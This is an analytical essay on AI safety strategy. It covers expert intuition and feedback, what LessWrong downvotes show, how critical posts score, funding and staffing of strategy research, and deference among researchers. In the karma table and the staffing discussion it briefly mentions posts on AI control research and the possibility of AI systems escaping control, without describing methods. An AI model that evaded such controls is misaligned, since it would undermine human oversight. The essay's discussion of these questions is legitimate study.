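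A person's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate. The LessWrong poster claims to predict the results of actions "with high-accuracy", and readers were right to want evidence. Even trained judgement often does badly where cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, simple formulas were more accurate than the professionals in 63 and less accurate in 8.

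Strategic judgement only partly meets the conditions. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class as poker, where the outcome is uncertain but better moves reliably improve the odds. They put long-term political forecasting near the opposite extreme, because Philip Tetlock's research found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

The campaigner has probably had decent feedback on which mailings get an answer, so her hunch about the 60-page report deserves weight even if she gives no reasons for it. A hunch that lobbying will reduce the risk of human extinction by 2050 would deserve much less, because she has never had the chance to learn from the outcome of such a case. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skilled and unskilled judgment fractionated expertise, and warn that success at one task can make people overconfident about another. Much of AI strategy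 relies on hunches of the second kind, and those of prominent rationalists deserve no more weight than hers, since they have had no better feedback.

Judgements that at first go unexplained can sometimes be explained later. Researchers interviewed the nurses about particular infants and identified the cues they had been using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses. Similarly, Garry Kasparov saw patterns in chess that other grandmasters missed, but they could see that he was right once someone led them through the position. These cases cast doubt on the claim, which the post's author made to commenters, that one needs "a strategic mind" to follow strategic reasoning.

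LessWrong readers could likewise ask the campaigner about specific plans that failed instead of pressing her for a general proof. But a comment thread is a bad place for this. The nurses had skilled interviewers who assumed from the start that there was something to find.

She could also offer a track record instead of reasons. The post proposes measuring understanding by the ability to predict, which is close to what Kahneman and Klein recommend and should suit a forum that takes forecasting seriously. Before the reports go out, she could write down how many of 50 legislators' offices she expects to reply. If she gets several forecasts like this right and the man with the tidy paragraphs gets them wrong, readers have a good reason to listen to her, even though she still has no argument. This would not help with claims about the distant future, because those forecasts take decades to check.

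### What the downvotes can show

Commenters mentioned the post's negative karma but didn't give the score. The author took the votes as proof that rationalists "can't be reasoned with" and left the site.

Downvotes are evidence of hostility only to the extent that a hostile forum is more likely than a fair one to produce them. "Hostile" here means that readers vote strategic posts down because they are strategic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone begins with a probability of 0.3 that LessWrong is hostile. A hostile forum would downvote this post heavily with a probability of 0.9. A fair forum would do so almost as often, say with a probability of 0.8, because the post insults its readers and refuses to give reasons. Bayes' theorem then gives:

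P(hostile, given heavy downvotes) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

Out of 1,000 imaginary forums, 300 are hostile, and 270 of those bury the post. Of the 700 fair ones, 560 bury it too. That makes 830 forums that bury the post, about a third of them hostile. The downvotes therefore raise the probability that a forum is hostile by less than three percentage points. Someone who started at 0.6 would end at about 0.63.

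The result depends mostly on how a fair forum would have treated the post. If the chance of heavy downvoting on a fair forum were only 0.3, the probability of hostility would rise from 0.3 to 0.56. But the higher figure looks more realistic. A commenter who saw some merit in the post still called it "karma suicide", and the author admitted lacking the skill to present controversial ideas without attracting downvotes. A moderator in another rationalist community removed the same text as AI-written. The author denies this, but the suspicion alone could lead readers to downvote the post. The commenters were also mostly courteous, and one urged the author not to be discouraged by the score, which is less likely on a forum hostile to strategists.

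A calm, well-argued post on the same theme would have been a much better test of whether the forum was hostile. Suppose a hostile forum would bury such a post with probability 0.6 and a fair one with probability 0.05. The probability of hostility would then rise from 0.3 to 0.84 if readers buried the post and fall to 0.15 if they didn't.

The author treated almost every response as confirmation. They took downvotes as proof that rationalists were closed-minded, and requests for guidance as proof that rationalists would not use pattern recognition. When someone pointed out that rationalists already study their own biases, the author replied that they fail to act on the knowledge. These responses cannot all be confirmation, because if a result would raise the probability of a claim, the opposite result has to lower it. In the first example, a post that was not heavily downvoted should have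 reduced the probability of hostility from 0.3 to about 0.18. Someone who would not lower their estimate when a post does well has no grounds to raise it when a post does badly, so the post's reception cannot test the claim for them.

The claim could still be true. An employee who says that her company fires its critics, and is then fired, may well be right. Her firing would be strong evidence if she had made her criticism politely in a private memo, but weak evidence if she had called the whole board idiots, because most companies would have fired her for that.

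Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early 20th-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease. When many of them fell ill, he trusted his hunches more. A writer who addresses rationalists with contempt because they are expected to reject strategists will likewise provoke hostility that seems to confirm the expectation. *All Rationalists hate & sabotage Strategy* mentions several earlier bans from rationalist communities. These may be further evidence of hostility, or they may have come about the same way as the downvotes.

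### How other critical posts scored

The scores that other posts received are better evidence than what happened to this one. In 2025 Nate Soares, John Wentworth, Wei Dai, Marius Hobbhahn, Richard Ngo, Jan Kulveit and a member writing as Mass_Driver published posts on LessWrong arguing that people in AI safety were pursuing the wrong approach or lacked a good one.

| Post | Complaint | Karma | Score as of |
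|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* | People who fear AI soften their warnings | 530 | Late December 2025 or after |
| Wentworth, *The Case Against AI Control Research* | Research on containing untrustworthy AI misses the likeliest disasters | 387 | Late December 2025 or after |
| Wei Dai, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* | Work on problems that decision-makers already understand may do harm | 370 | Late December 2025 or after |
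| Hobbhahn, *What's the short timeline plan?* | The field has no detailed plan in case powerful AI comes soon | 362 | Late December 2025 or after |
| Mass_Driver, *We're Not Advertising Enough* | AI governance groups do too little public advocacy | 107 | About June 2025 |
| Ngo, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* | The field thinks too little about society and politics | 99 | About June 2025 |
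| Kulveit, *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* | Research on containing AI could backfire | 98 | About June 2025 |

Rationalists do not vote down all criticism of their strategy. Fourteen posts from 13 and 15 June 2025, chosen by date, not score, ranged from −23 to 215 points, and half had 25 or fewer. All seven critical posts scored far above 25, and Soares's was among the ten highest-scoring posts of the year. Patrissimo's 2010 essay, which accused LessWrong's readers of mistaking entertainment for self-improvement, also scored well.

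The table cannot show how such criticism usually fares. All seven posts come from lists of the year's highest scorers, so a strategic post that scored poorly could not appear. Several authors were already well known on the site. Soares is the president of MIRI, for example, and many readers will open a post because his name is on it. The scores for June 2025 are early, and votes may have come in since.

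One of the 14 posts from June is evidence on the other side. It was the only one with a negative score, so readers probably disliked it rather than merely overlooked it. The post argued that superintelligent AI poses no threat to human survival, which contradicts what many members believe. Readers may have disliked the conclusion or thought the argument was bad, and the score doesn't show which.

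To separate these explanations, a researcher could collect every post from one year that criticises the community's strategy, whatever its score. Raters who could not see the scores or the authors' names would judge each post's clarity, tone and quality of argument. The researcher would then compare each post's karma with that of similarly rated posts on other subjects, by authors of similar standing and in the same part of the site. If the posts criticising strategy still scored clearly lower, the accusation would have real support.

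Even this study would leave out the campaigner, because she never wrote a post. All seven posts in the table argue their case explicitly, so their success isn't evidence that LessWrong listens to people who can't. To find out whether it does, someone would have to find experienced organisers, negotiators and lobbyists who tried the forum and left, ask them why they left, and check how their forecasts turned out.

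## Whether strategy research is undersupplied

The field may have too few strategists, whether or not LessWrong drives them away. Rozendal and colleagues argued in 2019 that people working on existential risk should prioritize strategy research, meaning research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, over other kinds of research. They attached three conditions: the community knows roughly what it wants, further thought about values is unlikely to change that goal much, and the best way to reach the goal is still unclear.

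They believed existential risk met all three conditions. People who want to prevent human extinction are unlikely to abandon that goal. But it was unclear how much of the danger comes from each cause, when AI might take off, and whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, and the answers would change where money and people go. Earlier research had also proved useful by showing that AI and synthetic biology might threaten human survival, and each of these findings had changed the field's priorities.

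The alternative to strategy research is to act and learn from the results. Meeting legislators is a good way to find out how receptive they are. Rozendal and colleagues worry that people who act without a good strategy can do lasting damage, for instance if a clumsy first approach makes a government less likely to take existential risk seriously. Research gives vaguer advice, but there is more time to correct it before anyone acts on it. In the comments, Rozendal agreed that talking to officials and watching how they work is fairly safe, and said the danger comes from trying to change things.

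"A Case for Strategy Research" expects the value of strategy research to follow an S-shaped curve as a field matures. Progress is slow at first because the questions are vague and nobody knows which ones matter. It speeds up once someone has sorted them out, because each good answer suggests several new questions. Later, the big questions that remain are too hard or need information nobody has, so an extra researcher does more good on tactics. The paper placed existential risk early enough on this curve for strategy to come first, though it favored keeping some people on tactics and even on action. The curve is a plausible guess with no data behind it, and people in a field can't easily tell how far along it they are.

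The case also depends on having enough time. Strategy research takes years to become useful, so the sooner a catastrophe might come, the stronger the reason to act on one's current best guess. In 2019 the three authors were very unsure when powerful AI would arrive and were reluctant to act as if it were close. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in AI safety, warns in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it may arrive soon. If that is right, strategy research that could change a decision next year is still worth doing, but a programme that needs a decade is much harder to justify.

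Rozendal and colleagues also concede that lobbying would be a better use of money if the field already knows what to do and only lacks people with the power to do it. They accept, too, that someone may have to respond before the research is finished if a government is about to pass a bad law that would be hard to reverse. They also warn that strategy research can do harm, for example by giving malicious people ideas or by exaggerating the uncertainty so much that careful people hold back while careless ones go ahead.

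### When research is worth its cost

Suppose a group has 100 units of labour and two possible approaches. Each unit of labour produces one unit of value on the approach that works and nothing on the other. The group's first guess about which approach works has a 60% chance of being right. If the group puts all its labour into that approach, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60.

Now suppose the group first spends ten units on research that raises its accuracy to 80%. It has 90 units left, so the expected value is 0.8 × 90 = 72, a fifth more than the 60 it would get without the research. The group breaks even when 90*p* = 60, which is an accuracy *p* of about 67%, so research that only raised accuracy from 60% to 65% would lower the expected value.

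The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Expected value without the research | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 72 |
| The wrong approach does as much harm as the right one does good | 20 | 54 |
| The group ignores the findings three times out of four and keeps its first guess | 60 | 58.5 |
| The group has already done ten units of research, and ten more would raise its accuracy from 80% to 85% | 72 | 68 |

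The second row reflects Rozendal and colleagues' argument about harmful action, which makes research look much better. The third row reflects their proviso about influence. In this example, research is the worse choice unless the group acts on it at least a third of the time. The last row matters most for whether strategy research is undersupplied, because research can be very valuable without needing more people.

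The example's biggest flaw is that it leaves out learning by doing. Suppose the group skips the research and spends its first ten units trying out its guess, and that the trial exposes a bad approach half the time. The expected value is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 90 = 78, compared with 72 from research. But if the wrong approach does harm, as in the second row, the trial causes some of that harm, and its advantage over research shrinks to 56 against 54.

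Real groups also don't know how accurate their guesses are, and they can divide their labour between approaches. They rarely have a complete list of options, so a strategist can sometimes help most by thinking of a third approach, a benefit the example leaves out.

### How many people do it

The most detailed public count of the AI safety field dates from September 2025. It has about 620 full-time equivalents in technical research, at 68 active organisations, and 489 in non-technical work, at 45. Strategy is not one of the categories. The non-technical staff divide as follows:

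| Category | Full-time equivalents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | European AI Office, Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Research | 161 | Forethought, AI Impacts |
| Advocacy | 79 | AI Futures Project, MIRI |
| Forecasting | 20 | Epoch AI |
| Monitoring companies and supporting whistleblowers | 6 | AI Lab Watch |

The groups that most clearly do strategy research are tiny. Forethought, with eight people, studies how society should prepare for AI that enormously speeds up technological progress, and for the danger that a small group could use it to seize power. The AI Futures Project, with five, writes forecasts and detailed scenarios. The best known is AI 2027, a story of how companies might build superhuman AI within a few years. MIRI's governance team works on how countries could agree to halt development of superhuman AI and check each other's compliance. MIRI has five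 non-technical staff in the count, and AI Impacts has three.

These four groups have 21 people, or about 2% of the field. Adding everyone else in the research and forecasting categories, along with the 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, brings the total to about 231, or 21%. The broad definition of strategy research therefore includes about 11 times as many people as the narrow one.

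The figures are also rough, because they come from web searches, organisations' websites and guesses about how many staff at each organisation work on AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said his group has about 18 technical staff, not ten. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought only about a quarter of its 25 people belonged in the count. The figures mostly leave out company executives and others who make strategic decisions as part of another job.

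The change over time is clearer. In 2022 the same author estimated that about 300 people worked in technical safety and 100 in everything else. By 2025, technical work had therefore roughly doubled and non-technical work had grown almost fivefold. Much of the non-technical growth was in governance, and the European AI Office alone, which opened in 2024, accounts for about an eighth of it. A 2019 complaint that very few people in the field thought about anything except technical research is now out of date, but a complaint that too few people do the narrower kind of strategy research may still hold.

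### How much money there is

Funding is growing even faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a platform where people post proposals publicly.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
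| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The totals are roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion, although some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is particularly uncertain because the foundation has not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI.

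None of these figures separates strategy from other work. Manifund treats AI safety as a single category. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Strategy probably falls under governance instead. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for governance projects, which had a January 2026 deadline, lists strategic analysis alongside policy, law and international coordination. Strategists could therefore apply for money, but nobody outside the funder can tell how much they receive.

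An overall shortage of money does not seem to be limiting the field. Dividing $1.85 billion by the 1,100 people in the 2025 count gives about $1.7 million each, or more than $800,000 each if the number of people has since doubled. The comparison is crude, because some of the money will pay for computing power or be spent in later years, and some of those people work for governments or companies and don't depend on donors. Even so, it seems unlikely that a good strategist who is known to funders would go unpaid.

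Training programmes also indicate where the field's effort goes. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships in 2026. Perhaps 15 to 20 fellowships cover governance and policy, and they probably train several hundred people a year. Most of these governance and policy fellowships had plenty of applicants, yet a few still left places unfilled, which suggests that too few applicants met their standards.

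### Questions too tangled to hand to newcomers

In a 2017 post on careers in AI policy and strategy, Carrick Flynn explained why willing and talented people might still find nothing to do. He managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, and had recruited for the institute for over a year. He thought most of the important questions were too large and badly defined to give to a newcomer. For example, before a political scientist or an economist can study how countries could avoid an arms race over AI, somebody has to work out what would count as racing, whose decisions matter, and which parts of the question can be studied separately.

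Flynn called this work "disentanglement research" and named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as someone who does it well. He considered the skill rare and saw no reliable sign of it except past success. He had tried the work and failed, and joked that his best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". He expected most other people to have little to contribute directly until those with the skill had made more progress. He advised them to build careers in government and elsewhere so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. In the meantime, he thought one could safely recommend only three or four things to governments, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

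One commenter, who said he had an inside view of policymaking, replied that governments would not wait. If strategists kept quiet, officials would adopt less careful policies, and the people who had advised them early would keep their influence. Advising early also gives strategists a chance to present AI as a safety problem before others present it as a military advantage.

Another commenter doubted that untangling was the right skill. He had worked in medicine, and expected that if ten smart effective altruists theorised about the medical establishment, they would produce nonsense that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes. He argued that AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated, so the field might need people who have worked inside them more than people like Bostrom.

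Later developments support this reply. By 2026 the scarcest governance staff seemed to be experienced political operators and people who understand both policy and the technology, though there is little public evidence on this. Some untangling has also happened. One sample question in Flynn's post, from Ben Garfinkel, was what the plausible paths of AI development are and how their policy implications differ. The AI Futures Project now works on much the same question.

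Hiring more newcomers would not have solved the problem Flynn described. His post may have made it worse, as one reader complained, by telling people that they were badly needed and then that they were probably no good at the work. This reader suggested that Bostrom design an essay test of a page or two, so that anyone could find out in an afternoon whether they were good at it. Another asked for three examples of good disentanglement research and a list of open questions. Both suggestions would take little effort. A funder could also pay a few experienced people to break large questions into smaller ones and publish those, giving newcomers something to work on.

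### Slow feedback

Rozendal expects companies to have much better strategies than organisations working on existential risk, because a company can see whether it is making a profit, while an organisation trying to prevent human extinction has no similar measure of success. Rozendal and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how much good a strategy project did, even after it is over, and they think it very likely that some projects are a waste.

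The difficulty of judging strategy research could easily keep its supply low. A talented researcher may prefer a field where she can tell whether she is improving, and a funder who cannot tell whether a confident strategist is a good one may fund something else. The same problem affects policy work more broadly. A grantmaker in AI governance argued in 2026 that hands-on experience of advocacy is less useful than people think, because advocates often disagree about which of their actions helped.

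Rozendal and colleagues quote Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, as advising people to start by getting a feel for the research landscape rather than searching for the single most important problem. Someone who begins with a modest question finds out sooner whether they are good at this work. A commenter under Flynn's post proposed a forecasting competition on AI, which would also give feedback within months. Both ideas would be more useful to a funder for deciding whom to support than for deciding which strategy to pursue.

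More funding for strategy research would help if some of it paid for reviews of past advice. A researcher could take strategic advice published around 2019, check which of it depended on predictions that turned out to be wrong, and find out whether anyone followed it. Without such reviews, hiring more strategists would mostly produce more plans that nobody knows how to rank.

### Strategy discussed in private

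Strategy research may also look scarce because strategists don't publish it. In 2019 Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong member, said that few people who worked on strategy professionally had engaged with the ideas about it that he had been posting. He wasn't sure whether they didn't read the site or didn't feel comfortable discussing strategy in public. Rozendal guessed that it was a bit of both. Someone at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI could get quick comments from colleagues and had little to gain by posting on a forum.

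Secrecy is sometimes sensible, because a plan to influence a company or government may stop working once the other side reads it, and a paper on how a disaster could happen might help someone cause one. Rozendal and colleagues accept both points but still want researchers to write up their rough mental models, even when these fall short of academic standards.

When groups keep all their strategy research private, they duplicate each other's work. Suppose three groups each spend six months working out how a treaty on AI chips might fail, and none of them publishes. Together they have done 18 months of work and learned little more than one group could have in six. Someone counting publications would also think that nobody had studied the question. The supply of strategy research is therefore larger than it looks from outside, but much of it is useful only to the people who did it and their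 friends.

Paying researchers for the time it takes to write, and counting useful blog posts toward promotion, would do more about this than hiring more people into the same private circles, which would do little. Outsiders would also need a way to reach funders. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, that Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and that Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. An unknown strategist might do better with a public proposal on Manifund, but Manifund expects to give away only about $8 million in 2026.

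### Problems that funders do not recognise

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) offers a different explanation for neglect. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it and are therefore unlikely to release an AI system while they can see it is unsolved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they might well release the system anyway. Legibility is a matter of degree, and Dai uses two categories only for simplicity. For most AI companies, a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem.

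Wei Dai's main conclusion is that work on legible problems may do no good or even some harm. Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has solved the legible problems, which will take five years, while the illegible ones need eight. If new researchers solve the legible problems in three years, the company will release the system two years earlier, leaving two years less to work on the illegible ones. Making an illegible problem legible delays release, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

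Researchers and funders are also likely to miss problems that leaders can't see, so these problems attract little work. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Wei Dai lists examples he has spent years trying to make legible to others. They include people's tendency to neglect risks when trying to do good, the difficulty of winning a race to build AI while maintaining high safety standards, and whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy. He thinks AI systems would need that competence to help with safety research. He doubts that even the greatest plausible effort could make all of these problems legible to the people who matter.

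Several commenters rejected the assumption that leaders wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to any problems that do delay a release. The argument then remains valid, but its conclusion is much narrower. If competition leads companies to release systems with known and serious flaws, few problems delay a release, and solving a legible problem simply makes the system safer.

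Some problems may also be neglected because they are not very important. One commenter worried that the post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and toward "navel-gazing", and asked for examples of alignment problems that once looked obscure and now look obviously important. This is a fair request, since a funder who backed every idea that nobody understood would mostly back bad ideas. A list of past cases, including the ideas that came to nothing, would show how often neglect turned out to be a mistake.

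The post's reception is some evidence about strategy research. In a comment on the 2019 article, a reader named Max doubted that this kind of research would find many more considerations important enough to change the field's priorities. He thought many existed, but that people had already found nearly all the ones this research could reliably uncover, and he invited Convergence to prove him wrong within a few years. In 2025, Wei Dai thought he had found such a consideration. He was shocked that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple argument in two or three decades, and took this as a sign of how bad people are at strategic thinking. A LessWrong moderator also said he had never heard the argument.

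But one commenter's reaction was "duh". She saw the same logic in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who chose his projects partly by asking which problems AI companies were not yet working on. Others thought people in AI safety were already acting on the idea, and cited MIRI's move to public outreach as an example. If they are right, the field had the insight but had not written it down clearly, which is a smaller failure than missing it. In that case, this example does not refute Max's doubt.

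More money would not fix this by itself. Only about 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, and if they can't recognise a problem, doubling their budgets will mostly fund more work on problems they do recognise. A commenter on the 2019 article suggested that a foundation with $10 billion should occasionally spend a million on projects most people think are crazy, as start-up investors do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something fairly similar. According to Manifund, it gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve quick grants, so an odd proposal has to convince only one of them.

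### Whether effective altruists overlooked malaria vaccines

Richard Ngo has raised a similar question outside AI, asking whether effective altruists overlooked malaria vaccines. They cared about malaria. GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, has recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, for most of the time since 2011. If speeding up a vaccine would have saved more lives, then years of careful work comparing charities went into a less effective strategy.

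The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, took more than 30 years to reach the public:

| Date | What happened | Main funders |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Scientists at the company now called GSK create RTS,S | GSK, working with the US Army |
| 2001 | GSK and the health charity PATH begin developing it for African children | GSK and the Gates Foundation |
| 2009–2014 | Researchers test it on about 15,000 children in seven African countries | GSK and the Gates Foundation |
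| 2015 | European regulators give a favourable opinion, but advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) ask for pilot programmes before wider use | |
| 2019 | Ghana, Kenya and Malawi begin the pilots | Gavi, the Global Fund and Unitaid |
| 2021 | The WHO recommends RTS,S | |
| 2023 | The WHO recommends R21, a cheaper vaccine developed at Oxford | |

Effective altruists can hardly be blamed for the early years, because GiveWell did not exist when the Gates Foundation began paying for the work, and the movement had little money when the large trial started. They also didn't ignore vaccines entirely. In 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of about $5 million to PATH to help bring RTS,S sooner to the comparison areas in the three pilot countries.

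The best argument that an opportunity was missed concerns the gap between 2015 and 2019. The first phase of the pilots cost roughly $50 million, which the WHO did not secure until late 2016. Open Philanthropy could have afforded that by then. But more than two years of preparation followed, so a donor who offered the full amount in 2015 might have saved a year at most.

To compare that with bed nets, suppose that $5,000 spent on nets saves one life, so $50 million would save 10,000. If a vaccine in wide use saves 40,000 children a year, a donor spending the same amount to bring the whole rollout forward by a year would need at least a 25% chance of success to match nets. The true chance may have been lower, because lack of money was only one cause of the delay and other funders did eventually pay. Still, the comparison is close enough that someone should have done this calculation in 2015.

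A charity evaluator could easily have missed this opportunity. GiveWell mainly looked for charities with strong evidence that an extra donation would save lives, and no charity was asking the public to help start the vaccine pilots a year early. Finding the opportunity would have meant starting from malaria deaths and asking what could reduce them fastest, which is what Rozendal and colleagues meant by strategy research. To show that effective altruists neglected such research, a critic would have to find out whether anyone at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy considered the pilots in 2015 and, if so, why they decided not to fund them.

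## How deference concentrates strategic decisions in a few people

Hiring more strategists does little good if they mostly repeat one another. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, thinks something like this happened in AI safety, and cites himself as an example. In 2016, he told people who asked that he was working on decision theory because it would show what kinds of agent are possible and so, eventually, how to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he wishes he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew maths. He still thinks his original answer was a true and useful argument for the work, though it wasn't his main reason for doing it.

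### How people come to agree without thinking independently

Suppose a respected researcher called Ruth decides that AI safety depends on solving a certain mathematical problem, and publishes her reasons. Ten colleagues read her essay. None has time to check it properly, but Ruth is usually right, so they sensibly adopt her conclusion. When someone asks one of them why the problem matters, "because Ruth thinks so" would sound lazy, so he gives an argument, perhaps one he thought of after agreeing with her.

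A newcomer who talks to all ten colleagues hears different arguments for the same conclusion and assumes the question is nearly settled. She starts work on the problem and explains it to the next newcomer. Ruth notices that everyone now agrees with her and becomes more confident. They may all discuss strategy every day, but only Ruth has compared the problem with the alternatives, so if she overlooked a better one, the others have missed it too.

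Debate doesn't easily correct this, because the colleagues' belief doesn't depend on the arguments they give. If a critic refutes one argument, they offer another. Benson-Tilsen often sees this when he brings up reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. People raise an objection, concede that it fails, stay uncomfortable and look for a new one. He suspects that many of them are following what they take to be society's judgement, and says this is usually the right thing to do about a moral question one hasn't studied. It becomes a problem when they make up reasons, because others then think that many people reached the same judgement independently.

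Sam Clarke made a similar complaint about forecasts in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). "Timelines" are estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive. Clarke suspects that people in AI safety treat each other's timelines as independent when nearly all of them may come from the same ten or so forecasters. If so, people would be more confident than the evidence justifies, and groups of friends would drift toward the same date for no good reason.

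One commenter under Clarke's post had followed such a chain in 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said many smart people they trusted were saying so. He asked a couple of those people, and they had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The milestone came about a year later, so the people who told the commenter had done well to believe Hassabis, but together they provided little more evidence than he did alone.

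Even someone who listens only to arguments can end up deferring. Another commenter described being told that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons. The listener thinks the reasons changed her mind, but she may have been persuaded mostly by the speaker's reputation. She also hears only the arguments the speaker chose to pass on.

Borrowed conclusions are also harder to use. In his 2022 essay *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen points out that they come without the detailed thinking behind them, so people who hold them can't act on them well or revise them correctly when new evidence arrives. If someone proves that Ruth's problem has no solution, Ruth can probably say whether a weaker result would be enough, but her colleagues have to wait for her to tell them.

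### How many opinions fifty people have

Statistics gives a rough measure of how much information a crowd loses this way. Suppose *n* people each estimate a number, such as the year in which powerful AI will arrive, and someone takes the average. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

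If each person's error has a variance of σ², the error of the average has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent people, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 50 people are worth | 500 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 25 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
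| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fifty people whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about two independent opinions, and adding 450 more like them makes almost no difference. Averaging cancels the errors people make separately but not the ones they share. A crowd of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent opinions, where *r* is the correlation between its members' errors.

If each forecaster is typically off by ten years, the average of 50 independent forecasts would be off by about 1.4 years. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be off by about seven years. A newcomer who mistakes the correlated forecasts for independent ones will think the average is about five times as precise as it is.

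The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair of people is equally correlated, and that the newcomer takes a plain average. It also applies to numbers, while many strategic questions are choices between different kinds of plan. The biggest practical problem is that *r* measures how correlated people's errors are, which is different from how much they agree. Fifty people may agree because the evidence is clear and they are all nearly right. Nobody can calculate the errors in forecasts of AI's arrival until it arrives, so nobody knows what *r* is for AI strategy. *r* could also be high without any deference, if people read the same books and make the same mistake.

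In a real community, only some people copy. Suppose that 40 of 50 forecasters copy one leader exactly and the other nine think for themselves. The leader's forecast then makes up 82% of the average, so the average is only about as informative as 1.5 independent opinions. But if the 40 say whom they are copying, a newcomer can count the leader once and ignore the copies. This gives her ten independent opinions without anyone doing more thinking.

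### Whether good researchers are good strategists

Neel Nanda thinks people in AI safety often defer to the wrong people on strategy. Nanda works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. After his talks, audiences ask him whether this research will help with alignment, or whether any of it matters if some companies ignore safety. In a 2025 LessWrong post, he complained that they take his answers far too seriously. He thinks a good research record is some evidence of good strategic judgement, but not strong evidence.

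Nanda thinks the main difference between technical research and strategy is feedback. An interpretability researcher with a wrong idea can often find out by running an experiment. Someone with a wrong idea about how governments will react to advanced AI may never get enough evidence to notice. He thinks some researchers do very well with quick feedback and much worse without it. This fits Kahneman and Klein's finding that people can have real expertise at one task and only false confidence at a related one.

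The two jobs also require different knowledge. Writing efficient code and knowing the tricks in the latest papers help a researcher a great deal, but they don't help much in judging whether the research will matter. That requires knowing things such as which companies are likely to build very powerful AI first, how much they would give up for safety, and whether disaster is likelier to come from systems that escape control or from people who misuse them. Most researchers, including Nanda by his own account, got their jobs without anyone checking whether they knew this. He gives more credit to people who have opened up a new line of research, especially more than once, but even they have mainly shown that they can reach an ambitious research goal, and the goal they chose may still not matter.

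Nanda tells people to ask what evidence they have that a speaker is good at strategy in particular. He also recommends learning many people's views well enough to argue for each, then combining them into an overall picture. He thinks forming one's own view is valuable but somewhat overrated.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied with some reasons to listen to prominent researchers. They can tell when someone else doesn't understand the field, which helps them decide whom to trust. They also hear confidential information and get time with important people. He thinks this usually improves their judgement, even though more people try to persuade them of things. He suggested asking researchers whether they work hard at strategy, since many will say they don't.

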